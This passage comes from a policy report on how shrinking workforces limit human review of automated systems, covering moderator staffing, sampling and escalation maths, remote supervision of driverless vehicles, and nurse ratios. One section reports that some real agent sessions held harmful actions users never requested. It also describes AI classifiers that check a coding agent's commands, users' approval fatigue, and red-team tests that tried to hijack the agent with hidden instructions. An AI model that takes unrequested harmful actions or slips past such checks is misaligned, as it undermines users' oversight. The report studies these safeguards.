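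The published figures also count moderators rather than the hours they work. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that few platforms state whether their moderators work full-time. Some count a moderator once for each language, so a person who speaks Danish, Swedish and English appears three times. Platforms don't report how much people post either, so outsiders can't calculate what share of posts moderators check.

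### Meta, YouTube and X

Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in the report it published in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the next one, according to Social Media Today. They cover Facebook, which has 264 million monthly users in the EU, and Instagram, which has 297 million. Many people use both, so Meta has between 50,000 and 95,000 users per moderator.

Meta's language figures make even this range doubtful. Meta listed 45 Portuguese-speaking moderators in its April 2024 report and 2,154 for the first half of 2025, along with 3,045 Spanish speakers. It is unlikely to have hired 2,000 people to moderate posts from Portugal. Trujillo and colleagues note that Meta also uses its Spanish and Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU, so not all of their hours go to EU content.

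YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work doesn't depend on language but did not explain who they are or what they do. It also counts accounts as users instead of counting people, and its 479 million monthly users exceed the EU's population. A ratio of moderators to users based on these figures would mean little.

X had 2,294 moderators for 115 million EU users in 2023, or one for every 50,000 users. Zhong reported in *Twitter only has about a dozen people moderating half of Europe* that fewer than a tenth of these moderators mainly spoke a language other than English. In its report for late 2025, X listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had in total.

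The figures for TikTok in 2026, Meta in 2026 and X in 2023 all work out to at least 50,000 users per moderator. The similarity may be a coincidence, since each company counts its users and staff differently.

### Whether quality fell

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in late 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of that year. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether accuracy fell after the staff cuts. In TikTok's filing under the new template, 97.6% is the precision, the share of automated actions that were right. The filing also gives an accuracy of 91.8%, the share of all automated judgments that were right, including decisions to leave posts alone.

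Accuracy can be very high even if the software misses many violations, because most posts are harmless. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but only 52% recall, meaning its software caught about half of the content that broke the rules. YouTube's recall was 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for ads, a gap so wide that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed since the Act began to apply. This is compatible with TikTok's 97.6%, because the 30% covers only appealed decisions. A spammer whose advertisement is removed usually posts another one, while someone who loses a holiday photo to a nudity filter is more likely to complain. The 30% also covers several platforms, includes account suspensions,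 and doesn't separate people's decisions from software's.

Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 shows how much an estimated error rate depends on the denominator. Users complained about 2.25 million removals of ordinary content, and Facebook restored 786,000 items. That is 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of the 23.8 million removals. The true error rate probably differs from both, because many people never complain about a wrong removal, and a platform may also restore a post that did break its rules.

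TikTok's 97.6% accuracy figure is harder to reconcile with its own complaint figures. An error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.5 million wrong automated removals in half a year, but TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of complaints, or about 6.9 million times. Some of those complaints concerned restricted posts rather than removed ones. But even if 2.4% of all 258.7 million actions TikTok took on its own initiative were wrong, that would be only 6.2 million errors, and not everyone affected would have complained. The error rate must therefore be higher than 2.4%, unless TikTok is lenient on appeal or many of the complaints concern decisions outside that total, such as those made after a notice.

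Reversal rates for complaints also vary between platforms, from 40% at Instagram and 30% at Facebook to 27% at YouTube and 6% at X. X's low rate is weak evidence of accuracy because three-quarters of its complaints never reached a decision, and it reversed about a quarter of those it decided. X also took a median of 104 hours to handle a complaint, compared with 12 minutes at Instagram.

Facebook's figures allow a rough check on whether human review makes a difference. The table shows how often software made the removals in each category and how often Facebook restored content after a complaint.

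| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 46% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |

Facebook reversed fewer of the contested removals in the categories where moderators made more of the removals. This could be because moderators make fewer mistakes than software. But a moderator reviewing a removal may also hesitate to overrule a colleague, and it may be easier to see that a photo isn't pornographic than that an insult isn't harassment.

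### What outside bodies found

Dispute bodies outside the companies have less reason to defend the original decision. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. For Facebook, Meta received 491 decisions, and 295 went against it. Meta reports that it implemented the decisions in 32% of disputes.

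These cases are an even smaller and less typical selection than internal complaints, with about one for every 12,000 complaints Facebook received about removed content and closed accounts. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions, but TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that these include default wins for users in cases where the platform never sent the disputed content.

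The figures also depend on how easy it is to complain. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that in October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's channels for challenging decisions did not comply with the Act. Meta disagreed and said it had already changed its appeals process (The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025)). If the Commission is right, the figures omit some users who had good cases but gave up.

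There is no good evidence on whether moderation quality fell when TikTok cut its staff. The new template should allow fairer comparisons from late 2025, but TikTok had already made its cuts by then. Meta's more recent cut will be easier to study, though Meta's early figures are mixed. Compared with the previous half-year, reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose 38% and reports of bullying on Facebook fell 30%.

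### Languages with one moderator or none

In small language communities, a platform has few potential moderators to hire and little advertising income to pay them. These communities are the closest parallel in content moderation to a region that is losing its qualified workers.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderator counts from 2023 and 2024 with estimates of how much people post in each language. In the EU, 16 million X users, 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users had no moderator for their national language. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common.

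The published figures also include languages with very few moderators. In late 2025, Facebook and Instagram shared one Maltese-speaking moderator, two Latvian speakers and three Estonian speakers. Three people are too few to keep even one Estonian speaker on duty day and night, and the thousands of Spanish-speaking moderators can't cover for them.

Meta reduces this problem by sending posts that need no language skills, such as nude photos, to a pool of about 4,600 reviewers worldwide. This approach works much less well for threats and insults. Machine translation could widen the pool, but *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of translated Mandarin posts differently from native speakers.

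Moderation software learns less well in languages with little training data, a problem that the Social Science Research Council's *Content Moderation in the Global South* describes for Tamil, Quechua and others. This can limit automation where moderators are scarce and it might otherwise be most useful. Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 don't show a simple pattern of this kind in Europe.

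| Language | Moderators, Facebook and Instagram | Automated actions on Facebook content later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 5.9% |

Apart from Maltese, the small languages have low reversal rates. The software may make fewer mistakes in them, perhaps because it only acts on obvious cases. But Meta may also find fewer of the software's mistakes if hardly anyone at the company can read the posts. Meta listed no Irish-speaking moderators but reversed 6.3% of automated actions in Irish, so it must have decided those cases some other way.

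### Company choices, not a shortage of people

The number of TikTok moderators per user fell by 53% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Staff cuts account for about 70% of that fall and user growth for the rest. In Japanese care homes, by contrast, the growth of monitoring devices accounts for nearly all of the corresponding fall.

TikTok reduced its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 between 2023 and late 2025, while Snapchat, which could recruit from the same population, increased its own from 15 to 56. The number of Danish speakers hardly changes from one year to the next, so TikTok's cuts were not a result of ageing.

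The companies present their choices as improvements in technology. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) describes a combination of staff and automation, with trials of language models intended to make moderation faster and more accurate. Meta has announced plans to replace moderators with AI, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the new systems as a way to enforce its rules more accurately. Better software is a legitimate reason to need fewer people, but employing fewer people also saves wages, and outsiders can't tell from the published figures which mattered more.

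Meta has also decided to intervene less. The Danish centre cites research by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after it announced looser policies. A company that removes less content needs fewer moderators, even if its software has not improved.

A platform willing to pay could reverse these cuts within months, at least in widely spoken languages, but a care home in Akita with 20 vacancies and no applicants doesn't have that option.

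### What the work does to moderators

Moderators have to look at violence, sexual abuse and suicide, so their hours are harder to extend than those of someone who checks invoices. Meta acknowledges that the work is difficult. It uses outside companies for much of its moderation and requires them to offer individual and group counselling and a 24-hour support service.

Many moderators have described the support as inadequate. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor. People who join a lawsuit are probably worse affected than their colleagues, so these cases don't show how common the disorder is among moderators.

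Automation could help by sparing people the worst material. Once a moderator has identified a video of child abuse, matching software can remove every copy without anyone watching it again. But *Inside content moderation* (2025), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that platforms pass unclear and particularly sensitive cases to people. It adds that automation does not always give moderators more time for difficult decisions, despite hopes that it would.

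In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike over the company's plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. They objected that their own decisions had trained the AI. If TikTok dismisses experienced moderators, it also loses people who could tell when the AI is wrong.

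## Ways to make fewer reviewers go further

An organisation short of reviewers can have them check only some cases, give part of the checking to software, have each person look after more machines, or hire reviewers abroad. These methods miss different kinds of error, so a manager has to decide which errors she can accept.

### Random sampling

When a reviewer checks a random sample, what she finds depends on how common errors are and how many cases she reads. If a share *p* of a system's decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − *p*. If errors occur independently, all *n* decisions in a sample are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

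> Chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Cases checked | Hours at three minutes each | If 1 decision in 100 is wrong | If 1 decision in 10,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 15 | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 150 | Almost 100% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | Almost 100% | 95% |

One reviewer can find a common error in two days but would need most of a working year to find a rare one, even though the rare error may do the most harm.

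The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she catches only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. The doctors in the experiment with AI-drafted replies missed roughly two-thirds of the errors, so reviewers like them would need about three times as many cases.

Sampling is better at measuring errors than at removing them. Suppose the system that makes 1,000 decisions a day gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer who checks 2% of the decisions reads 600 cases in a 30-day month and finds about six errors. She can then estimate that the true error rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.2%, but about 294 of the roughly 300 errors the system made that month remain uncorrected.

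The precision of her estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of decisions. If the system grew to 10,000 decisions a day, 600 cases a month would measure its error rate just as well. Sampling is therefore especially attractive where deployment is growing faster than the workforce. But the number of uncorrected errors would also grow, from 294 a month to 2,994.

An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. A platform that wanted equally precise estimates for all 24 official EU languages would need 24 samples. At 600 cases each, the review would take 720 hours and require people who can read every language, including less common ones such as Maltese.

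Finding a single error is much more useful if the error has a cause that staff can fix. If the system misreads a certain type of form, a reviewer who finds one misread copy can have colleagues look up all the others.

### Sending selected cases to a person

With selective escalation, the system handles most cases itself and passes uncertain or high-stakes ones to a person. The heart-monitor filter and MASAI's risk scores direct reviewers' time similarly.

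The system needs a score for how likely it is to be wrong and a threshold above which a case goes to a reviewer. An organisation can set the threshold by cost:

> Escalate if: chance of error × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the error > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs €3, a wrong decision costs €300, and the reviewer catches every error. Any case with more than a 1% chance of error is then worth escalating. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the threshold rises to 2%. If a wrong decision costs €30,000, the threshold for a perfect reviewer falls to 0.01%, so almost every such case should go to a person, whatever the system's confidence score.

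An organisation short of staff may instead set the threshold by capacity, sending reviewers as many cases as they can handle, starting with the least certain. This is easier to plan, but it means nobody has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The table compares the options for 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. The figures are invented, and the reviewers in the example catch every error in the decisions they review.

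| Cases sent to a person | Number of cases | Errors caught | Average minutes per case | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 500 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| The least certain 5% | 500 | 50 | 6 | 50 |
| The least certain 20% | 2,000 | 75 | 4.5 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 3 | 500 |

Escalating the least certain 5% of cases to reviewers catches ten times as many errors as a random sample of the same size. It cuts the workload by 90% rather than 95%, because these cases take twice as long to review as the average case. A manager who staffed for the average of three minutes a case would have half the reviewers she needs.

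The remaining cases take longer because the software has already dealt with those that have an obvious answer. The ones left may involve missing documents, contradictory facts or a situation the rules don't cover. The mix of cases can also change, as it has with self-driving cars. Motional, an American developer, told Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote-assistance requests in 2022 but only about 6% now, because the cars learned to steer round most of them. These are shares of the requests, so they don't show whether staff now have less to do, but the experience staff gained with obstacles in 2022 is less useful today.

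Escalation may help reviewers catch errors, because people searching for something are less likely to miss it when it is common. In the example, one in ten escalated cases contains an error, compared with one in a hundred overall. But escalation also takes away the easy cases that gave reviewers a rest and that beginners could learn on.

When reviewers check the least certain 20% of cases, the 25 errors that remain are in cases where the system was confident. This can happen when an unusual case looks like a familiar one, or when somebody typed the wrong income into the form and the software calculated correctly from it. Checking a random sample of the confident cases can find these errors, but lowering the threshold a little won't, because the score doesn't reflect them. Reviewers would have to check about 960 of the 8,000 confident cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the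 25 errors. Organisations that escalate uncertain cases therefore still need to sample the confident ones, as do platforms that remove posts without human review.

### Software that checks software

A second AI model can read the first model's output and block whatever looks wrong. It can also summarise a long file for a reviewer, which saves reading time but hides any important fact the summary leaves out. Blocking can save more labour, because a person may not have to review the output at all.

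One of the largest comparisons of automated and human checking concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask permission for many of these commands by default. In "auto mode", a separate AI classifier judges each command instead. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

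The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals also show how much their judgments overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the human reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Paying people to approve every command as well would have achieved very little, at least with reviewers like these.

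The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, instead of six. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

Two AI models may make many of the same errors because developers train them on similar data. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are unrelated and 10% when they are identical. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, two language models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model from another company therefore adds less protection than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

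The classifier's 89% score should be treated with some caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers, who were not working on their own code, had less at stake. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the study, which matters because software that blocked every command would score 100%. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

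Other tests support the same conclusion. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. When the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded. These were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than 720 different attempts would be.

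The testers and the classifier judged the commands separately, so these results don't show how seeing the software's verdict first would affect a person's decision. The British mammography experiment described earlier suggests that an "all clear" from a second model could make a reviewer less careful. An organisation that wants both checks would do better to record the person's judgment before showing them the software's verdict.

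### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. If a robot runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up one-tenth of a person's time, so one person can look after ten:

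> Fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Here that is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The "+ 1" is the machine she is helping while the others run. Either halving the length of each intervention or doubling the time between interventions would raise the fan-out to 19.

The formula gives an upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fan-Out Revisited* that earlier models often overestimate this limit because they confuse how long a robot can manage alone with how long its supervisor believes it can. A supervisor who doesn't trust the robots and checks each one every four minutes can handle five rather than ten. Too much trust leaves robots idle, or worse, after they run into trouble.

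The formula also assumes that the machines take turns. If each needs help at random times, with the same averages as before, a standard queueing model gives these results for one supervisor:

| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Machines running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 8.8 |

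At the supposed limit of ten machines, a quarter are stopped at any moment. Adding five more increases the number working by barely one. Whether this matters depends on the machine, since a floor-cleaning robot can stay stopped for five minutes but a bus blocking a junction has to move sooner.

### Japan's driverless buses

Japan was 21,000 bus drivers short in 2024, and its economy ministry expects the gap to reach 36,000 by 2030, according to Adnkronos' *TOKYO REPORT* (2026). The government hopes driverless vehicles will fill part of the gap. The Digital Agency's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's mobility plan, says each remote monitor will have to watch several vehicles, and eventually dozens, for the technology to relieve the labour shortage.

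Japan is still a long way from that. Its first Level 4 service, in which vehicles operate without a human driver under set conditions, opened in the town of Eiheiji in 2023. One remote monitor oversaw up to three seven-seat carts on a two-kilometre stretch of walking trail (The Japan Times, 2023). By May 2026 the authorities had issued 12 Level 4 permits, and the Digital Agency notes that driverless services still cost more than ones with drivers. The government's target is 10,000 self-driving service vehicles by 2030. If all of them ran at once, operators would need about 3,300 monitors at three vehicles each, or about 330 at thirty each.

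Remote monitors are only part of the staff. The self-driving company TIER IV, in a March 2026 draft for the government research agency NEDO, assumes that each driverless bus currently ties up two people, one who monitors it remotely and one who waits nearby to drive out if it gets stuck. That is one more than an ordinary bus with a driver. The staff needed per bus are:

> Staff per bus = (1 ÷ buses per monitor) + (1 ÷ buses per on-site responder)

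If a monitor watches three buses but each bus keeps its own responder, each bus needs 1.33 people, which is still more than one driver. If responders also cover three buses each, that falls to 0.67, and replacing the 36,000 missing drivers would take 24,000 people. If monitors and responders each covered ten buses, it would take 7,200. The savings depend on the responders as much as on the monitors, and a responder can't cover buses in another town.

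Over six days of trials in 2024, a TIER IV minibus in the city of Hitachi made 30 runs totalling 156 kilometres, and the driver on board intervened 240 times, or once every 650 metres. At 20 kilometres an hour, that is about once every two minutes. If a remote monitor needed one minute for each intervention, the fan-out would be three buses per monitor.

The result is less discouraging than it looks. The bus misread a special signal 70 times, and TIER IV addressed this fault by retraining the software. The driver also stepped in early to avoid holding up traffic, and a driverless bus might have resolved some of those situations by waiting. But parked cars caused another 42 interventions, and some are difficult for a bus to judge alone. For example, it may stop behind a line of cars waiting to enter a shop when it should go round them.

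At present, somebody has to drive out to a bus that gets stuck in this way. If the round trip and the work take 40 minutes, one responder can cover seven buses if each gets stuck once every four hours. TIER IV wants the remote monitor to advise the bus instead, for instance by confirming that it may pass the parked car. With warnings from roadside sensors, the monitor could do this before the bus stopped. The company assumes this would reduce the staff needed but has not yet shown by how much. It also notes that one person can cover fewer buses when several have trouble at the same time.

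Operators have been cautious about removing people. When Iyotetsu Bus began a Level 4 self-driving route in Matsuyama in December 2024, it kept an employee in the driver's seat with hands on knees, according to JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute. The bus therefore needed as many people on board as before. The company planned a city route with an empty driver's seat from March 2026. Japan's transport ministry offers up to ¥400 million for each leading project under its 2026 subsidy scheme, and up to ¥20 million in separate support for reducing staff.

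### Remote staff for robotaxis

American robotaxis have much higher ratios. In its February 2026 reply to Senator Markey, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reported about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously. When a car's software can't resolve a situation confidently, it sends a question, and any available agent with the right training answers, usually within seconds. The software then determines whether to follow the advice.

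Waymo does not disclose the number of requests, but the fan-out formula gives a rough estimate. If an answer takes 30 seconds and agents are never idle, a ratio of 43 cars per agent means that each car asks for help every 21 minutes on average. If agents are busy only half the time, each car asks every 43 minutes. Some cars are parked or charging at any given time, so those on the road could ask more often.

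The service needs more labour than the ratio suggests. At the earlier estimate of 5.2 employees for each round-the-clock post, keeping 70 agents on duty takes about 360 people. Waymo also needs mechanics, cleaners and people who fetch stranded cars, and it says the agents are a small part of its support staff.

In December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

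The requests came together because they had the same cause. Suppose 700 cars request help in the same minute and all 70 agents are free. Each agent has ten requests to answer, and at 30 seconds each, the last car waits four and a half minutes. On an ordinary day, the same agents might answer 700 requests over ten minutes without keeping anyone waiting long. The queueing table above is too optimistic for days when many cars need help at once, because it assumes that machines need help independently of one another.

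Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a certain order, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, saw it as a reason to regulate how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

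Waymo paused the service during the outage and afterwards updated the software so that cars with information about a power cut would request human confirmation less often. This reduces delays but means that no person confirms more of the cars' decisions. Zoox, a competitor, says in its letter to Markey that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available when they have too much to do.

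*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) estimates that Waymo's fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles. At the February ratio, a fleet that size would need 93 to 105 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. Expansion works against this, however, because the cars now drive in 15 American cities and keep meeting situations for which they have no script (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026).

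### Reviewers in other countries

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. The company's letter gives unusual detail on what it requires of them:

- English at the upper-intermediate level (B2) or better;
- a valid Philippine driving licence and a clean driving record;
- training on local road rules and a test for each type of request;
- retraining every six months.

Distance itself is a small obstacle. The median one-way delay between a car and an agent is 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when agents are advising a car that continues to drive itself, though it would matter more if they steered.

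Companies can cover night shifts, which are hard to staff, by hiring reviewers in distant time zones. At 11 p.m. in San Francisco in winter, it is 3 p.m. the next day in the Philippines, so an American company can have people there review during their daytime. A Japanese company can't, because the Philippines is only an hour behind Japan. It would have to hire in Europe or the Americas, where few people read Japanese.

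Licensing requirements rule out more jobs for reviewers abroad than language does. Driving licences are common everywhere, but a doctor abroad often needs a licence from the place where the patient is, and few people outside Japan hold its care-worker qualification. Such requirements exist partly so that a regulator can discipline someone who does the job badly. A company that hires a foreign contractor to check its decisions generally remains responsible for those decisions to the people they affect, so it has to supervise reviewers it doesn't employ. Waymo supervises such reviewers through its contractors and its own managers, and a team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies.

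That division of labour limits the savings, because the difficult requests left after the simple ones go abroad still need experienced people at home, who are the hardest to recruit. Physical work can't be sent abroad either. Somebody in a Japanese care home has to lift the resident, even if a reviewer overseas could look at the alert.

Offshore review may also face legal limits. Senator Markey's office investigated remote operations and found that Waymo was the only major American operator using remote staff overseas. It criticised the practice as a risk to safety, security and privacy. The senator plans a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how much signal delay is allowed and what qualifications staff need. His office also doubts the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, citing a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car.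 If a car can follow bad advice, the skill of remote staff matters more, whether they work overseas or in the United States.

An ageing country can add reviewers by hiring people abroad, without needing more births or immigrants. But those people's own countries may need them too, and the Philippines already sends many nurses and care workers abroad. If several ageing countries recruit from the same pool of well-qualified English speakers, they will bid against each other, so hiring abroad works much better for one company or country than for all of them at once.

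### Approving what AI agents do

Office workers who use AI agents also supervise machines. An agent asks its user for approval before it takes certain steps, so the user is a human in the loop, though their job description probably doesn't mention reviewing. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%.

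Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. The experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness, because the testers should have refused every one. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and it resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals.

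People pay more attention when they are asked to approve something bigger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task. Many probably want a different design and see no danger in the plan, but they must have read enough of it to object. An employer with little review time could ask people to approve one plan instead of fifty commands, though an otherwise sound plan can still include a harmful step.

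Many users had stopped checking each step before auto mode became the default in August 2026. By June, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber cites an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

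These users may still be supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the same study found experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. They have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), which takes less time but works only while they are watching. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each comment before it goes out.

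Auto mode returns some decisions to the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users see fewer prompts this way, so they should tire of them less, but when a request arrives they may have spent the past hour on another task and not know what the agent has been doing. They then have to read back through its work before they can judge the request, and if they are running four sessions, more than one may be waiting for them.

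## Rules that tie deployment to the people available

An employer who loses reviewers can usually keep the system running and give the remaining reviewers more cases, because none of the AI rules described earlier limits how many cases one person may handle. Lawmakers could set a limit, or allow staff cuts only after a test. Some critics of current policy would replace review of each case with oversight of the system as a whole, and others would drop human review wherever the machine does better alone.

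### California's nurse ratios

A 1999 California law required the state's health department to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for each type of hospital unit by January 2002 (statute reproduced by FindLaw). The ratios took effect two years late, after long rulemaking and years of litigation, according to a letter from the California Nurses Association (2025), the union that sponsored the law.

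An intensive care nurse may have at most two patients, and a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward at most five. In 2008 California lowered the maximum in step-down units, whose patients need close monitoring but not necessarily life support, from four patients per nurse to three (California Department of Public Health's *AFL 07 26*). It also lowered the maximum in telemetry units from five to four. A telemetry unit with 24 patients then needed six nurses on duty instead of five. At the earlier estimate of 5.2 employees per round-the-clock post, that is about 31 nurses on the payroll instead of 26.

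The ratios apply "at all times", so a nurse who goes to lunch has to hand her patients to a colleague who can take them without exceeding the ratio. The ratios are also only a minimum, and National Nurses United's *Ratios* explains that hospitals must add nurses when patients are sicker.

The evidence on whether the law helped patients is mixed. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and found that Californian nurses on medical and surgical wards had two fewer patients each. They estimated that Californian staffing levels would have reduced deaths among surgical patients by 13.9% in New Jersey and 10.6% in Pennsylvania. But they compared the states at one point in time, and Californian hospitals may differ in other ways. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) followed Californian hospitals before and after the law. Hospitals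 that had been below the standard improved their staffing, but their patients' outcomes did not improve more than those at other hospitals.

A later study from Australia is more encouraging. In 2016, Queensland introduced nurse-to-patient ratios on many wards in 27 hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that had no ratios and found that deaths within 30 days fell significantly only in the hospitals with ratios. They estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost. Ratios probably help patients where they raise staffing, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

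Hospital operators object that a ratio increases the demand for nurses but not the supply. If the telemetry unit loses one of its six nurses and can't replace her, it has to move four patients out, and those patients might be safer with an overstretched nurse than without a bed. The unions reply that better conditions attract staff. National Nurses United's *California Safe Staffing Ratios* credits the law with improving recruitment and retention. If that is right, a ratio makes a shortage somewhat smaller, but the effect would have to be very large to offset a workforce that shrinks every year.

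A hospital that can't meet its nurse-to-patient ratio with registered nurses alone can use licensed vocational nurses, who have less training, for up to half of the nurses on many units, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022). Only registered nurses may work in emergency triage or newborn intensive care. A hospital that still falls short risks a fine of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for later ones. It can avoid the fine if the shortage was unpredictable, it acted promptly and it had exhausted its on-call list. In an ageing region the shortage is predictable, so this exception would rarely apply.

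The state can also suspend the rule, as it did for some hospitals in December 2020, when COVID-19 patients filled the wards. In June 2026, however, it extended the ratios to acute psychiatric hospitals.

### What a cap on AI review would count

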